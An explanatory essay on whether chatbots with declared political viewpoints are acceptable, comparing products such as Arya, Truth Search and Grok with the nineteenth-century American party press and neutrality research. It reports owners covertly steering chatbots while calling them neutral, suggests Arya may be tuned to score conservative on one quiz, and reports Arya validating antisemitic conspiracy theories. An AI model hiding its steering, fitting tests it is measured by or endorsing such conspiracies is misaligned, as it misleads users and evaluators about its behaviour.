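# Whether openly partisan chatbots are acceptable on the model of a partisan press

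## What is an openly partisan chatbot, and do any exist?

An openly partisan chatbot is one whose owner, meaning the company or person who controls its training and instructions, publicly states the political viewpoint it speaks from. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, do not fit this description, because their owners offer them as general assistants for people of any politics. A few smaller products do, most clearly Arya, a chatbot that the American social network Gab advertises as Christian and conservative.

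Democracies have long accepted newspapers that declare a party loyalty, and some people think they should also accept chatbots that declare a viewpoint. Critics reply that a chatbot may influence far more people than a newspaper, that few companies make chatbots, that outsiders can hardly see how an owner steers one, and that users believe assistants are neutral. Someone who buys a party newspaper knows which party it supports, so a partisan chatbot is comparable only if its owner declares its viewpoint truthfully and its users know what that viewpoint is.

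A chatbot has a lean if its answers consistently favour one political side, whether or not anybody intended it. Steering is any deliberate step by the owner that changes the lean. Openly partisan chatbots are easy to confuse with two other sorts. Some owners steer a chatbot towards one side and hide this by calling it neutral. Other chatbots lean unintentionally because of the text and methods used to build them, and their owners may not know about the lean. Users get no warning in either case.

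A company can also steer its chatbot toward balance. Training it to give both sides of every dispute deliberately changes the lean of its answers, and the result is not free of politics. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a comparison of seven chatbots by the Washington think tank Brookings, draws on Stanford researchers who argue that perfect neutrality is impossible, partly because moderate positions are political too. When a chatbot is described as "neutral", that is therefore best read as its owner's claim.

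### How a lean enters a chatbot

Chatbots run on large language models, which are statistical programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible next words. A political lean can enter at four points.

- Training text: if the text that a model learns from contains more argument from one side, the model's answers tend to reproduce the imbalance.
- Fine-tuning: in this further training, which shapes how a model answers after it has learned from large bodies of text, an owner can reward answers that favour one side.
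- System prompt: these standing instructions, which the model reads before each conversation and which users usually do not see, can tell it to distrust certain sources or to take a certain line.
- Retrieval: when a chatbot searches for sources and builds its answer on them, an owner can restrict the search to outlets of one political colour.

Training text is the usual explanation for an unintended lean. Brookings points to Reddit, a discussion site whose users lean left, and to Wikipedia as large sources of training material. The other routes are easy for an owner to use. The researcher David Rozado fine-tuned models towards chosen political positions with only modest computing power and a small amount of custom data, Mind Matters (2024) reported. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that changing the system prompt can quickly alter a chatbot's behaviour without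 a full update of the model.

### Which products are openly partisan?

Gab's chatbot, Arya, is openly partisan by the definition above. Gab says that Arya was "built with Christian values and conservative principles", as quoted in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. In an email to users, reproduced in Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI*, Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, boasted that no other model reliably lands in the "right-wing quadrant" of the political compass quiz, and he presented this as a founding feature of the product.

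In *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America's Political and Cultural Wars* (2025), Steven Lee Myers and Stuart Thompson of the New York Times discuss it alongside Enoch, another chatbot made for right-wing users. An earlier product, GIPPR, was named after Ronald Reagan's nickname, and Charisma News reported its launch as a conservative alternative to the chatbots of "the Radical Left and Big Tech". Its promoter, Jeff Bermant, also called it "a truthful AI chatbot". Party newspapers also claimed both to take a side and to tell the truth, so Bermant's claim does not by itself put GIPPR outside the definition.

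Truth Search is a harder case. Trump Media & Technology Group, the company behind President Trump's social network Truth Social, launched it in August 2025 using technology from the search company Perplexity. Devin Nunes, the company's chief executive, promoted it in political terms, saying that it would make the platform "an even more vital element in the Patriot Economy", according to 404 Media's *Trump Is Launching an AI Search Engine Powered by Perplexity*. PC Gamer reported that the company also promised the tool would "exponentially increase the amount of information available to its users".

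Truth Search drew on a short list of outlets. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) compared its answers to seven questions with those Perplexity's public website gave at about the same time. Six questions concerned politics, including what happened on January 6, 2021 and whether Donald Trump lost the 2020 election, and one asked whether a new film was any good. Fox News was the most common or only source in all seven Truth Search answers, and the other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. The public site cited Wikipedia, NPR, Politico and others, with no overlap between the two lists. Perplexity told Axios that any such restriction would have been Truth Social's choice, and Truth Social's announcement did not mention one.

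Brookings classes both Truth Search and Arya as chatbots explicitly designed to be conservative, which seems to give Truth Search too much credit for openness. Anyone on Truth Social can guess the owner's politics from the brand, but that is different from being told that the answers are partisan, and Trump Media didn't announce the one step it seems to have taken to steer them. Truth Search falls between openly partisan chatbots and those whose owners steer them without saying so.

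Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI built and SpaceX now offers, is one of the chatbots that owners steer while calling them neutral. Musk's politics are well known, and many people think of Grok as the conservative chatbot, but he says it is committed to "political neutrality" and to being "maximally truth-seeking". The Decoder's article *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarised the newspaper's analysis, which found that changes to the system prompt moved the answers to the right on more than half of the political questions asked.

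The owners of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek do not market them as partisan. In June 2026 a Google spokeswoman said the company designs Gemini to give "balanced responses" and to take no ideological side. A spokesman for Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it trains the model "to treat different political viewpoints equally". Mediaite reported both statements in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. OpenAI has published its own method for measuring political bias in ChatGPT, using 500 prompts, and so treats a lean as a fault to find and reduce. Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek answered the Washington Post's request for comment.

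These four fit best among the chatbots whose lean nobody intended, but that classification is provisional because it depends on what people inside the companies meant to do. Brookings states that the liberal skew of chatbots has sometimes been deliberate. It also notes that Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of America's founders and of Nazi soldiers, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias in training. If so, a deliberate adjustment had a political result that Google did not want. American companies now also have a commercial reason to call their products neutral, because an executive order seeks to limit federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality".

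### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post compared six models' answers to political questions with what their owners say about the models. Researchers had designed the questions to show how chatbots handle disputed issues. Each model had to answer in 30 words, with personalisation switched off. A reporter marked each answer as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both, and the Post also checked that the models answered consistently. Mediaite gives the full breakdown, and Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports the same percentages for the four American companies it covers.

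| Chatbot and model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek (V4 Pro) | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Gab (Arya) | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude (Opus 4.8) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok (4.3) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini (3.1 Pro) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The surprising result in the table is that Arya, which its owner sells as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers and only right-leaning ones in 3%. On this measure it was to the left of Grok, which its owner calls neutral, and it gave left-only answers more often than Claude did.

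Mediaite describes Grok and Gemini as the most balanced of the six. Gemini nearly always gave both sides in a single answer, and according to The Decoder, it was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer territory. Grok came out near the middle because it took the left's side on some questions and the right's on others, so a user who asks it one question is quite likely to get only one side. On transgender rights it gave only the right-leaning position, which matches Musk's public stance, and The Decoder infers that somebody intervened on that topic.

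Thirty words leave little room for qualification, so the test shows which argument a model produces when it has space for only one or two. This is useful because many people ask short questions and read short answers. The limit still allowed models to give both sides, as Gemini did in almost every reply. But the test cannot show how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation, whether it would give the other side when asked, or whether its facts are right. The sample is also small. ChatGPT's model gave one right-only answer, which made up 3% of its total and implies about thirty questions. Scoring one answer differently would therefore change a result by about three points. The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini would remain, but the difference between Claude's share of left-only answers and Grok's could disappear.

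One reporter scored the answers, so there is no second judgment to compare. The categories are also coarse, since an answer counts as left-leaning whether its case is mild or fierce. The Decoder objects that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a missing conservative argument need not be a sign of bias. That objection is fair for some questions but weak for others that science does not settle. For example, GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, and it argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

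### The Brookings comparison

Brookings had reached a different result for Arya in 2025. It gave two political quizzes to ChatGPT, Claude, Meta's Llama, Gemini, Grok, Arya and Truth Search. The Political Compass Test asks whether respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements and places each respondent on an economic and a social scale. The Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz has 16 questions and a single scale, from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each question three times, each time in a new conversation, and used the most frequent answer. If a chatbot declined to choose an option, they told it to pick one, up to five times.

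Arya scored as the most conservative of the seven on both scales of the Political Compass, and Pew's quiz placed it in the rightmost category, "faith and flag conservative". Asked to rate the two main American parties from 0 to 100, it gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both 50 or did not respond. Its three answers differed on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes scrambled the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly".

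Truth Search scored as more liberal on both scales of the Political Compass and as "outsider left" on Pew's quiz, though it cited almost exclusively conservative outlets. The sources often had little to do with the question. For a statement about public funding of broadcasters, it cited one article on public broadcasting and others on education and the Chinese Communist Party. Axios had also found that the restriction changed the sources cited but not the substance of most answers. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass since earlier testing, but Pew's quiz classified it among "establishment liberals". Gemini refused to answer throughout, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, refused often.

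Brookings lists several known faults of such quizzes. They reduce complicated beliefs to a point on a scale and miss what happens in long conversations. Counting only the most frequent answer hides how unstable the answers are, which matters a good deal for Arya. OpenAI adds that people rarely ask a chatbot such questions. The Post's questions came closer to ordinary use because the models had to write an argument instead of picking an option.

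### When the label and the answers disagree

Arya's results may differ because Gab changed the model between the two tests, or because the tasks were different. Brookings asked Arya for its preferences and offered a list of options, while the Post asked for a few words on an issue. Fine-tuning could easily make Arya sound conservative on the first task but not on the second. This is more likely because Torba boasts that Arya lands on the right of the political compass, the same test that Brookings used. An owner who wants a chatbot to look conservative can train it for that test, and the underlying model may still have the same left lean as its competitors. The Decoder suggests something similar about Grok, which probably learned from the same data as other chatbots or from their outputs. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, found no public information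 on how Gab trained Arya, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) ran a third test for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, published in July as *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*. They sent ten chatbots prompts built around antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and rated 162 of Arya's 180 responses as high-risk, meaning the responses could contribute to radicalisation. For mainstream chatbots, the rate was one in 30. Across the study, the most common harm in the higher-risk responses was validating conspiracy theories.

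That study does not contradict the Post, because it did not measure political lean and its prompts were meant to provoke. A chatbot can give a standard progressive answer on health insurance and still agree with a user who blames Jews for immigration. Sakhawat, Islam and Farhin (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, conclude that tests along a single axis cannot adequately describe a model's politics, and Arya illustrates this. Its label is inaccurate in two ways. Someone who chose it for conservative policy arguments would have received only the opposing arguments half of the time in the Post's test. Someone who took "conservative principles" to mean ordinary conservatism would not expect it to endorse conspiracy theories about Jews.

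Other chatbots show the same mismatch as Gab's. Truth Search draws on conservative sources but scores as liberal on political quizzes. Grok's position depends on who is measuring it. Americans who rated chatbots' answers in a 2025 survey judged it the most left-wing of the major models, as Andrew Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture*. An owner's statement is enough to make a chatbot openly partisan, but it does not establish which way the answers lean. People who see the answers may also never see the statement. From July 2025, X users could tag Arya's account in a post and get a public reply. Within weeks it had posted more than 56,000 replies, many of them in front of readers who, as Blue Square Alliance Against Hate notes, did not know who was behind it.

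## How did the partisan press work, and what made it tolerable?

For most of the nineteenth century, American newspapers openly supported a political party. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006), in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, studied daily papers in the country's largest cities and found that 89% of those covering politics in 1870 declared a party affiliation. By 1920, 62% called themselves independent, or 40% without those that used a hybrid label such as "independent-Republican".

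Papers were open about which party they supported. National directories listed a paper's party beside its circulation and subscription price, and its news columns left little doubt. When a bribery story embarrassed the Republicans in 1872, the Albany Evening Journal, a Republican paper, told its readers that "the libel was invented by knaves but it is retailed by fools".

### Who paid for party papers

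Politicians paid for some papers directly. As secretary of state, Thomas Jefferson used State Department money to pay Philip Freneau, whose National Gazette attacked Jefferson's Federalist opponents. Others owned papers. Thurlow Weed, a party boss in New York State, bought the Rochester Telegraph to support his candidates and later ran the Albany Evening Journal. Editors could also hope for a government job, such as postmaster.

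Public printing was a steadier source of income. Cities had to publish new laws in local newspapers, and elected officials chose which papers got the work. *Newspapers and Parties* (Petrova, 2009) quotes the 1897 charter of Ithaca, New York, which required council members to designate a paper "fairly representing the political party to which they respectively belong". Brooklyn capped its spending on such notices at $100,000 (about $1.5 million in 2000 dollars), shared among four party papers. Party papers also had easier access to party meetings and state legislative hearings than independent ones did, and party officials told members they had a duty to subscribe.

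In return, the party expected support for all its official decisions. The Detroit Free Press, a Democratic paper, refused to back Horace Greeley, the Democratic candidate for president in 1872. It risked losing its standing as the party's paper, and its editor had to raise money to buy out an owner who disagreed with him.

Patronage seems not to have let the party in office starve its rivals' papers. *Do Newspapers Serve the State?* (Gentzkow, Petek and colleagues, 2012) examines what happened to each party's daily papers when control of a state government changed hands between 1869 and 1928. The winning party's papers gained no measurable share of circulation, except in the South after the Civil War, where readers and advertisers were poor and few papers competed. There, the Democratic papers' share of daily circulation rose by about ten percentage points when Democrats took over from Republicans.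 The study has only limited evidence on city and federal patronage. Outside the postwar South, though, an opposition paper could usually live on its readers and advertisers while its party was out of office.

### Why many papers became independent

In 1870 a newspaper owner could often earn more by pleasing a politician than by selling papers. Paper made from rags was expensive. When the New York Times began in 1851, the newsprint in each copy cost about as much as the one cent readers paid for it. Manufacturers then switched to wood pulp, and between 1870 and 1910 the price of newsprint fell by about four-fifths after adjusting for inflation. Cities also grew, and Americans went from buying one daily paper for every twenty inhabitants in 1870 to one for every four in 1920. Advertisers supplied half of newspapers' income in 1880 and 64% in 1910.

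*The Rise of the Fourth Estate* includes a simple model of how these changes affected an owner who had to decide whether to print a story. Suppose that the story would attract C extra readers, that each reader brings in a in advertising, and that each copy costs c to print. The commercial gain from printing it is then C(a − c). The story also has a political value, θ, which is positive if it helps the owner's side and negative if it hurts, and r measures how much the owner gains or loses from that. The owner prints the story if C(a − c) + rθ is above zero, or in other words if

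θ > −C(a − c)/r.

For example, suppose printing a scandal about a newspaper owner's own party would cost the owner $150 in lost favours and attract 10,000 extra readers, at a profit of one cent each. The readers would bring in only $100, so the owner suppresses the story. If the city grows and the story would attract 30,000 extra readers, the gain is $300 and the owner prints it. Larger markets, cheaper paper and more advertising all give owners more reason to print news that hurts their own side.

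The evidence fits the model reasonably well. Independent papers had a larger share of circulation in bigger cities, and their share rose faster in cities that grew faster. Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that population growth explains about a third of the rise in that share between 1870 and 1920. They cannot cleanly separate the other causes because costs, advertising and competition all changed together.

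Petrova tested the role of advertising more directly with data from 1880 to 1885. Papers were more likely to be independent where local advertising rates were higher. Independence might have raised the rates, so she also compared Massachusetts towns with different limits on billboards and handbills. Those limits affected demand for newspaper advertising but probably had nothing to do with the local papers' politics, and the result held. Politics mattered too. County capitals, where officials had more printing contracts to hand out, had fewer independent papers despite higher advertising rates. New papers were more likely to be partisan if they started in a presidential election year.

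Independent papers were not necessarily neutral. The main difference, according to Petrova, was that a party could restrict what its own papers printed, while the editor of an independent paper could print what he liked. E. W. Scripps, who owned a chain of nominally independent papers, had them stress Republican ideas where the established paper was Democratic and Democratic ideas where it was Republican. Some papers dropped their party label and went on slanting the news. The tone of the press did become calmer, and words such as "slander" grew rarer in news columns. But someone who bought a slanted paper in 1920 was less likely to have been warned of its slant than someone who bought one in 1870.

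### What the party press cost its readers

Party papers sometimes printed made-up stories. In 1844 the Ithaca Chronicle, which opposed the Democrat James K. Polk, published an extract from the travels of a fictitious Baron Roorback, who described meeting slaves branded with Polk's initials. Democratic papers exposed the fraud, and "roorback" became an American word for a political lie told shortly before an election.

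Party papers also left out news that hurt their side, which readers could less easily detect. In September 1872, during a presidential campaign, the New York Sun published a letter suggesting that a congressman had used shares in Crédit Mobilier, a railway construction company, to buy favour with leading politicians, nearly all of them Republicans. Gentzkow and his co-authors read the coverage in seventeen papers, eight of which supported the Republican president, Ulysses Grant. That month, four of the eight alluded to the letter but never reported that it existed, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. The pro-Grant papers used "lie" or a synonym an average of about 1.6 times in an article's opening paragraphs, compared with 0.3 times in papers opposed to Grant.

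Fifty years later, reporters wrote more soberly, but party papers still suppressed stories. In April 1922 the Wall Street News revealed that the government had leased a naval oil reserve at Teapot Dome, Wyoming, to a private company. This became another Republican scandal, but Republican papers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about the oil leases for more than two weeks. Because both scandals hurt Republicans, the researchers could not tell from them whether Democratic papers did the same, though they guess so.

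How much this harmed readers depended on which other papers they could buy. In 1870, among large cities with a daily paper, a quarter had papers from only one party, and another 53% had papers from both parties but no independent one. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* treats both groups of cities as places where the news was probably biased and uninformative. That seems too harsh on the second group, because readers there who bought a paper from each party could have read the charges in one and the denials in the other.

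### How many cities had rival papers?

Smaller cities had fewer papers to choose from. *Competition and Ideological Diversity* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2014) counted the daily papers in 1,910 cities of 3,000 to 100,000 people in 1924.

| Daily papers in the city | Cities | Cities with both a Republican and a Democratic paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 960 | 0 |
| One | 612 | 0 |
| Two | 297 | 158 |
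| Three or more | 41 | 25 |

Only 183 of the 950 cities with a daily paper (19%) had one from each party. Even fewer had two papers that openly disagreed, because the count includes papers that had once declared a party but had since become independent. But among 12,188 small towns that had no daily of their own and received at least one from elsewhere, about 35% received papers from both sides. The data exclude the largest cities, which had the most papers.

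In cities that could support a second paper, two commercial pressures worked against each other. Readers preferred papers that shared their politics, which pulled every paper towards the local majority. Where the Republican vote was ten percentage points higher, Republican papers sold about 10% more relative to Democratic ones. But a new paper also needed readers the first paper did not already serve. James Scripps, E. W. Scripps's brother, said in 1879 that there was never room for a second paper of "precisely the same characteristics" as the first. The two pressures nearly cancelled out, so the second paper in a city was Republican 51% of the time if the first was Republican and 48% if the first was Democratic.

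Competition therefore produced some diversity, but less than was best for society, according to the researchers' model. The model implies that giving one owner the sole right to publish in a city would have reduced diversity, while a subsidy like the cheap postage Congress had given newspapers since 1792 would have increased it.

### External and internal pluralism

Media scholars distinguish external pluralism, where one-sided outlets balance each other across a media system, from internal pluralism, where a single outlet is balanced. The American party press offered only external pluralism, and only in places with rival papers.

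Britain lets newspapers be partisan but requires broadcasters to be impartial. Many papers support a party. The Daily Telegraph has long backed the Conservatives, and the Daily Mirror Labour. The industry's code of practice leaves papers free to campaign as long as they distinguish comment from fact. The Communications Act 2003, enforced by the regulator Ofcom, requires broadcasters to treat political controversies with "due impartiality". The word "due" gives them some latitude. They need not give every view equal time, and they can balance one programme with another in the same series.

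In Britain, readers of the Telegraph and the Mirror can watch the same news bulletins, which must report both sides. This makes a one-sided newspaper less risky, because a reader who sees no other paper can still easily hear the opposing case. British experience is therefore weak evidence for what would happen if every outlet took a side.

### The scarcity argument

The United States also required balance from its broadcasters for almost forty years. In 1949 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, adopted the Fairness Doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine* (2011) explains that stations had to give a reasonable amount of time to controversial public issues and include opposing views on them. If nobody would sponsor the opposing side, the station had to air it at its own expense.

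The justification was that radio frequencies are scarce. Two stations that use the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so the government has to license a few speakers and silence the rest. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court gave the example of 100 people who want licences when there are only ten frequencies. All 100 may have an equal claim, but 90 must stay off the air. The government can then ask those who get licences to act partly on behalf of those who don't. The case began when a Pennsylvania station broadcast an attack on the writer Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. The Court sided with Cook, saying that the Constitution did not protect "unlimited private censorship operating in a medium not open to all".

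Newspapers faced no such technical limit, and American courts protect their editors from similar rules. Yet a town with one daily could be worse served than a town with several radio stations. By the 1980s the contrast had become awkward for the doctrine's defenders. *End of Fairness At the FTC?* reports that the number of radio and television stations rose from 2,965 in 1950 to 10,422 in 1983, while the number of newspapers fell from 1,772 to 1,712.

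The FCC abolished the doctrine in 1987, arguing that competition among media had made it unnecessary, that it probably violated broadcasters' freedom of speech, and that it discouraged the debate it was meant to promote. The last argument depended on how the FCC enforced the rule. It mostly acted on complaints that a station had left out one side of an issue, and it rarely penalised a station for ignoring an issue altogether, so avoiding the issue was the safest choice. One station in Southern California dropped a series on religious cults it had already begun preparing because it feared the cost of a challenge. The rule was also open to abuse. Gattuso (2007), in *Back to Muzak?*, quotes Bill Ruder, an official in the Kennedy administration, who described a strategy of using the doctrine "to challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters".

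It is hard to tell how much debate the doctrine suppressed. Much of the evidence came from broadcasters, who had an interest in its repeal. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that radio stations carried far more news and talk after the repeal. But AM stations were also losing their music listeners to FM then, which gave them another reason to switch to news and talk. The scarcity argument also survived the repeal. A decade later, FCC Commissioner Susan Ness noted that the agency was still shutting down hundreds of unlicensed stations whose operators could not get a frequency, and the Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*.

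### The conditions for tolerance

Four conditions made a partisan press tolerable, though none held everywhere. One was that there were many newspapers. When the pro-Grant papers ignored the Crédit Mobilier letter, New Yorkers could read about it in the Sun, but people in many smaller towns heard nothing about it for weeks.

Papers also declared their allegiance. Greeley, a newspaper editor, wrote that people generally expected a party journal to praise and blame according to its party's interests. Readers who knew this could discount what the paper said, which may help explain why party papers seem to have had little effect on how people voted. Readers could tell from a paper's declared allegiance which way it would slant its news, but not which stories it had left out.

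Every paper printed the same articles for all its readers, so its opponents could buy a copy and answer it. Editors had good reason to read each other's papers, which arrived by post and supplied most of their news early in the century. Democratic papers were able to expose Baron Roorback because the story was in print. Copies also survived, so economists could compare 767 articles about Crédit Mobilier more than a century later.

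Finally, readers chose a paper knowing its politics. Circulation followed local voting closely enough to suggest that many people picked a paper because they agreed with it. Readers had less choice in the 612 smaller cities with a single daily in 1924, where anyone who disliked its politics had to find a paper from another city or go without.

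## Why might competing chatbots with declared viewpoints be acceptable?

The main argument for accepting openly partisan chatbots is that a democracy needs a variety of chatbots for the same reason it needs a variety of newspapers. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made this comparison most directly in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that nobody can build an unbiased AI system because "bias is in the eye of the beholder". He added that liberal democracies had already found the answer in a press that is "free and diverse", and that AI has to be diverse "for the same reason the press has to be diverse".

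LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away its Llama models for others to adapt, so his employer stood to gain from what he recommended. But he has continued to make the argument since leaving. Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, transcribed a United Nations speech in which LeCun repeated the comparison almost word for word, and TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying that "the plurality of the press contributes to a balanced depiction of reality". His main fear is that a few American and Chinese companies will supply everybody's information. He wants openly available models that any group can fine-tune for its own language, culture or politics. This is an argument for variety, and it applies to chatbots whether or not their lean is declared.

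In an interview about their book *Rewiring Democracy* (Jacobsen, 2025), security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders compare chatbots to employees instead. Schneier expects people to choose among many AI systems with different biases and values. He says a candidate who uses one to write speeches will want it to share the candidate's values, "just as you would choose human assistants who mirror your biases". He makes an exception for AI that acts as a neutral party, for example in settling a dispute or deciding who qualifies for a government service.

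Gab's Andrew Torba presents his chatbots as a counterweight. *Building Based AI and Redefining the AI Landscape*, an episode of his Parallel Polis Podcast, calls on Christians to "counterbalance a largely liberal-driven AI narrative". In an earlier blog post, quoted by Thalen in the Daily Dot, Torba wrote that every AI system Gab had tried was "skewed with a liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview". Founders of opposition newspapers reasoned similarly about the papers they disliked. The word "talmudic" is a hostile reference to Jews here, and a defence of variety may have to cover antisemitic products. LeCun accepts that there must be some limits, as there are to free speech.

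### The five premises

The case for openly partisan chatbots has five premises:

1. No chatbot can be fully neutral, so an owner who declares a viewpoint is more honest than one who claims to have none.
2. Rival viewpoints correct one another.
3. Adults may choose their own sources of political information.
4. Owners have a right to speak through their products.
5. The alternatives, one outlook shared by all chatbots or neutrality enforced by the state, are worse.

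The right to choose a source and the right to speak are values that no experiment could refute, although courts decide how far the law protects them. Whether rivals correct one another is a question of fact. The first and last premises combine factual claims with value judgments. Researchers can measure how neutral a chatbot is and observe what governments do with their powers, but calling one owner more honest, or one outcome worse, is a value judgment.

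The two rights might be enough to keep openly partisan chatbots legal. Anyone who thinks they also improve public debate needs to show that rival chatbots correct one another in practice.

### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the first premise in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They start from the philosopher John Rawls, who wrote that a neutral state might be one that does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", meaning a person's overall view of what is right and good in life. Rawls was writing about governments, but Fisher and colleagues think AI developers face the same difficulties.

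There are several arguments that neutrality is impossible in theory. The ideal rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everybody shares. Moderate views are a political position too, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Nor could anyone confirm that a developer had achieved neutrality. Judging by consequences would require knowing all the effects of an answer, and judging by intent would require knowing what the developer really meant.

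Making a chatbot neutral is also technically difficult. A model can pick up biases from its training text and from the people who rate its answers. Language models also choose words partly at random, so a model that was neutral on average could still give a particular user a one-sided answer.

The paper concludes that developers should get as close to neutrality as they can. It cites the philosopher Joseph Raz's observation that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and describes eight ways to approximate it. A chatbot can refuse a question, give related facts without answering it, set out all the reasonable views, or label its answer as biased. Its owner can make it answer all users the same way, make it mirror each user's politics, or publish its biases. The eighth way is to have many chatbots that differ from one another.

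In a small test of four models, Fisher and colleagues found large differences in how the models answered questions of political opinion. GPT-4o set out several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers and Llama 3.3 in about 8%. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and two people who checked a sample agreed with it only 75% of the time, so small differences mean little. The format of the test matters too, since a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, looked far more one-sided in the Washington Post's 30-word test.

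Owners can also reduce a chatbot's political lean once they know about it. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two colleagues made many models more neutral by slightly changing the models' instructions, and that more users trusted the results.

If neutrality comes in degrees, the first premise, that complete neutrality is impossible, is not enough to justify openly partisan chatbots. No judge is perfectly impartial either, but people still expect judges to try, and few would prefer a judge who openly favoured one side. The premise does count against an owner who claims complete neutrality, but not against one who promises to aim for balance and publishes test results. A chatbot's answers can also differ from its declared viewpoint, as Arya's left-leaning answers in the Post's test showed.

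### Can approval measure neutrality?

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that people on opposite sides of an issue approve of about equally, and as much as possible, rather than as a midpoint between left and right.

Suppose that x is a question and y an answer to it, and that s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) are the average approval that each side gives the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some answers cannot be improved on for one side without losing approval on the other. Economists call this set the Pareto frontier, written here as P(x). The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides:

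y* = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, for y in P(x).

The frontier excludes answers that both sides dislike equally. For example, an answer that scores 0.60 with both sides is slightly more even than one that scores 0.68 and 0.69, but it isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer the second. Refusing to answer would often be excluded for the same reason.

The researchers chose 20 American disputes about values, such as abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. For each, they took ten questions from Reddit posts, some calm and some angry, and collected eight answers to every question. Five were ordinary answers from different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, which were one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Then 7,434 Americans stated their own positions and rated answers without knowing which model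 had written them.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Each side's approval of the balanced answer was only about 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer written for it. The balanced answer came closest to the definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than 15%. Grok's ordinary answers were just as even but less popular, and they reached the frontier on only one issue in twenty. On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

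On some disputes, participants approved less of an answer when it also included the other side's case. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on cutting police budgets. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

People can approve of a wrong answer, so this measure suits disputes about values much better than disputes about facts, which the researchers deliberately left out. They also used a single survey question to split people into two sides on each issue, so a third position had no separate weight, although the definition allows for more groups. Giving each side equal weight is itself a political choice, and the researchers note that some people might prefer to weight approval by each side's size.

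A chatbot's owner can claim neutrality in the modest sense that both sides approve of its answers about equally, which outsiders can check. This weakens the idea that declaring a viewpoint is the only honest course.

### Do rival viewpoints correct one another?

The idea that competition between viewpoints helps people find the truth is much older than AI. In *Abrams v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Russian immigrants who had distributed leaflets against American intervention in Russia. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, writing that the best test of truth is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Hall's *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, published by Free Systems, argues that users should choose a chatbot's political viewpoint openly instead of letting it guess what they want. It quotes Holmes's dissent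 and John Stuart Mill's warning that someone who knows only his own side of a case "knows little of that".

Holmes and Mill support different arrangements. Holmes's competition could take place among one-sided speakers. Mill wanted each person to hear opposing views at their strongest. Rival chatbots would satisfy him only if each person consulted more than one, or if each chatbot gave a fair account of the other side. Stray and colleagues cite Mill in support of a single answer that includes both arguments.

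Fisher and colleagues turn Holmes's idea into a formula, which they call neutrality through diversity:

Var({Mᵢ(x)}) > k.

Here Mᵢ(x) is chatbot i's answer to question x, Var is the variance, a measure of how spread out the answers are, and k is a threshold. The condition holds if the variance of the chatbots' answers to the same question is greater than k.

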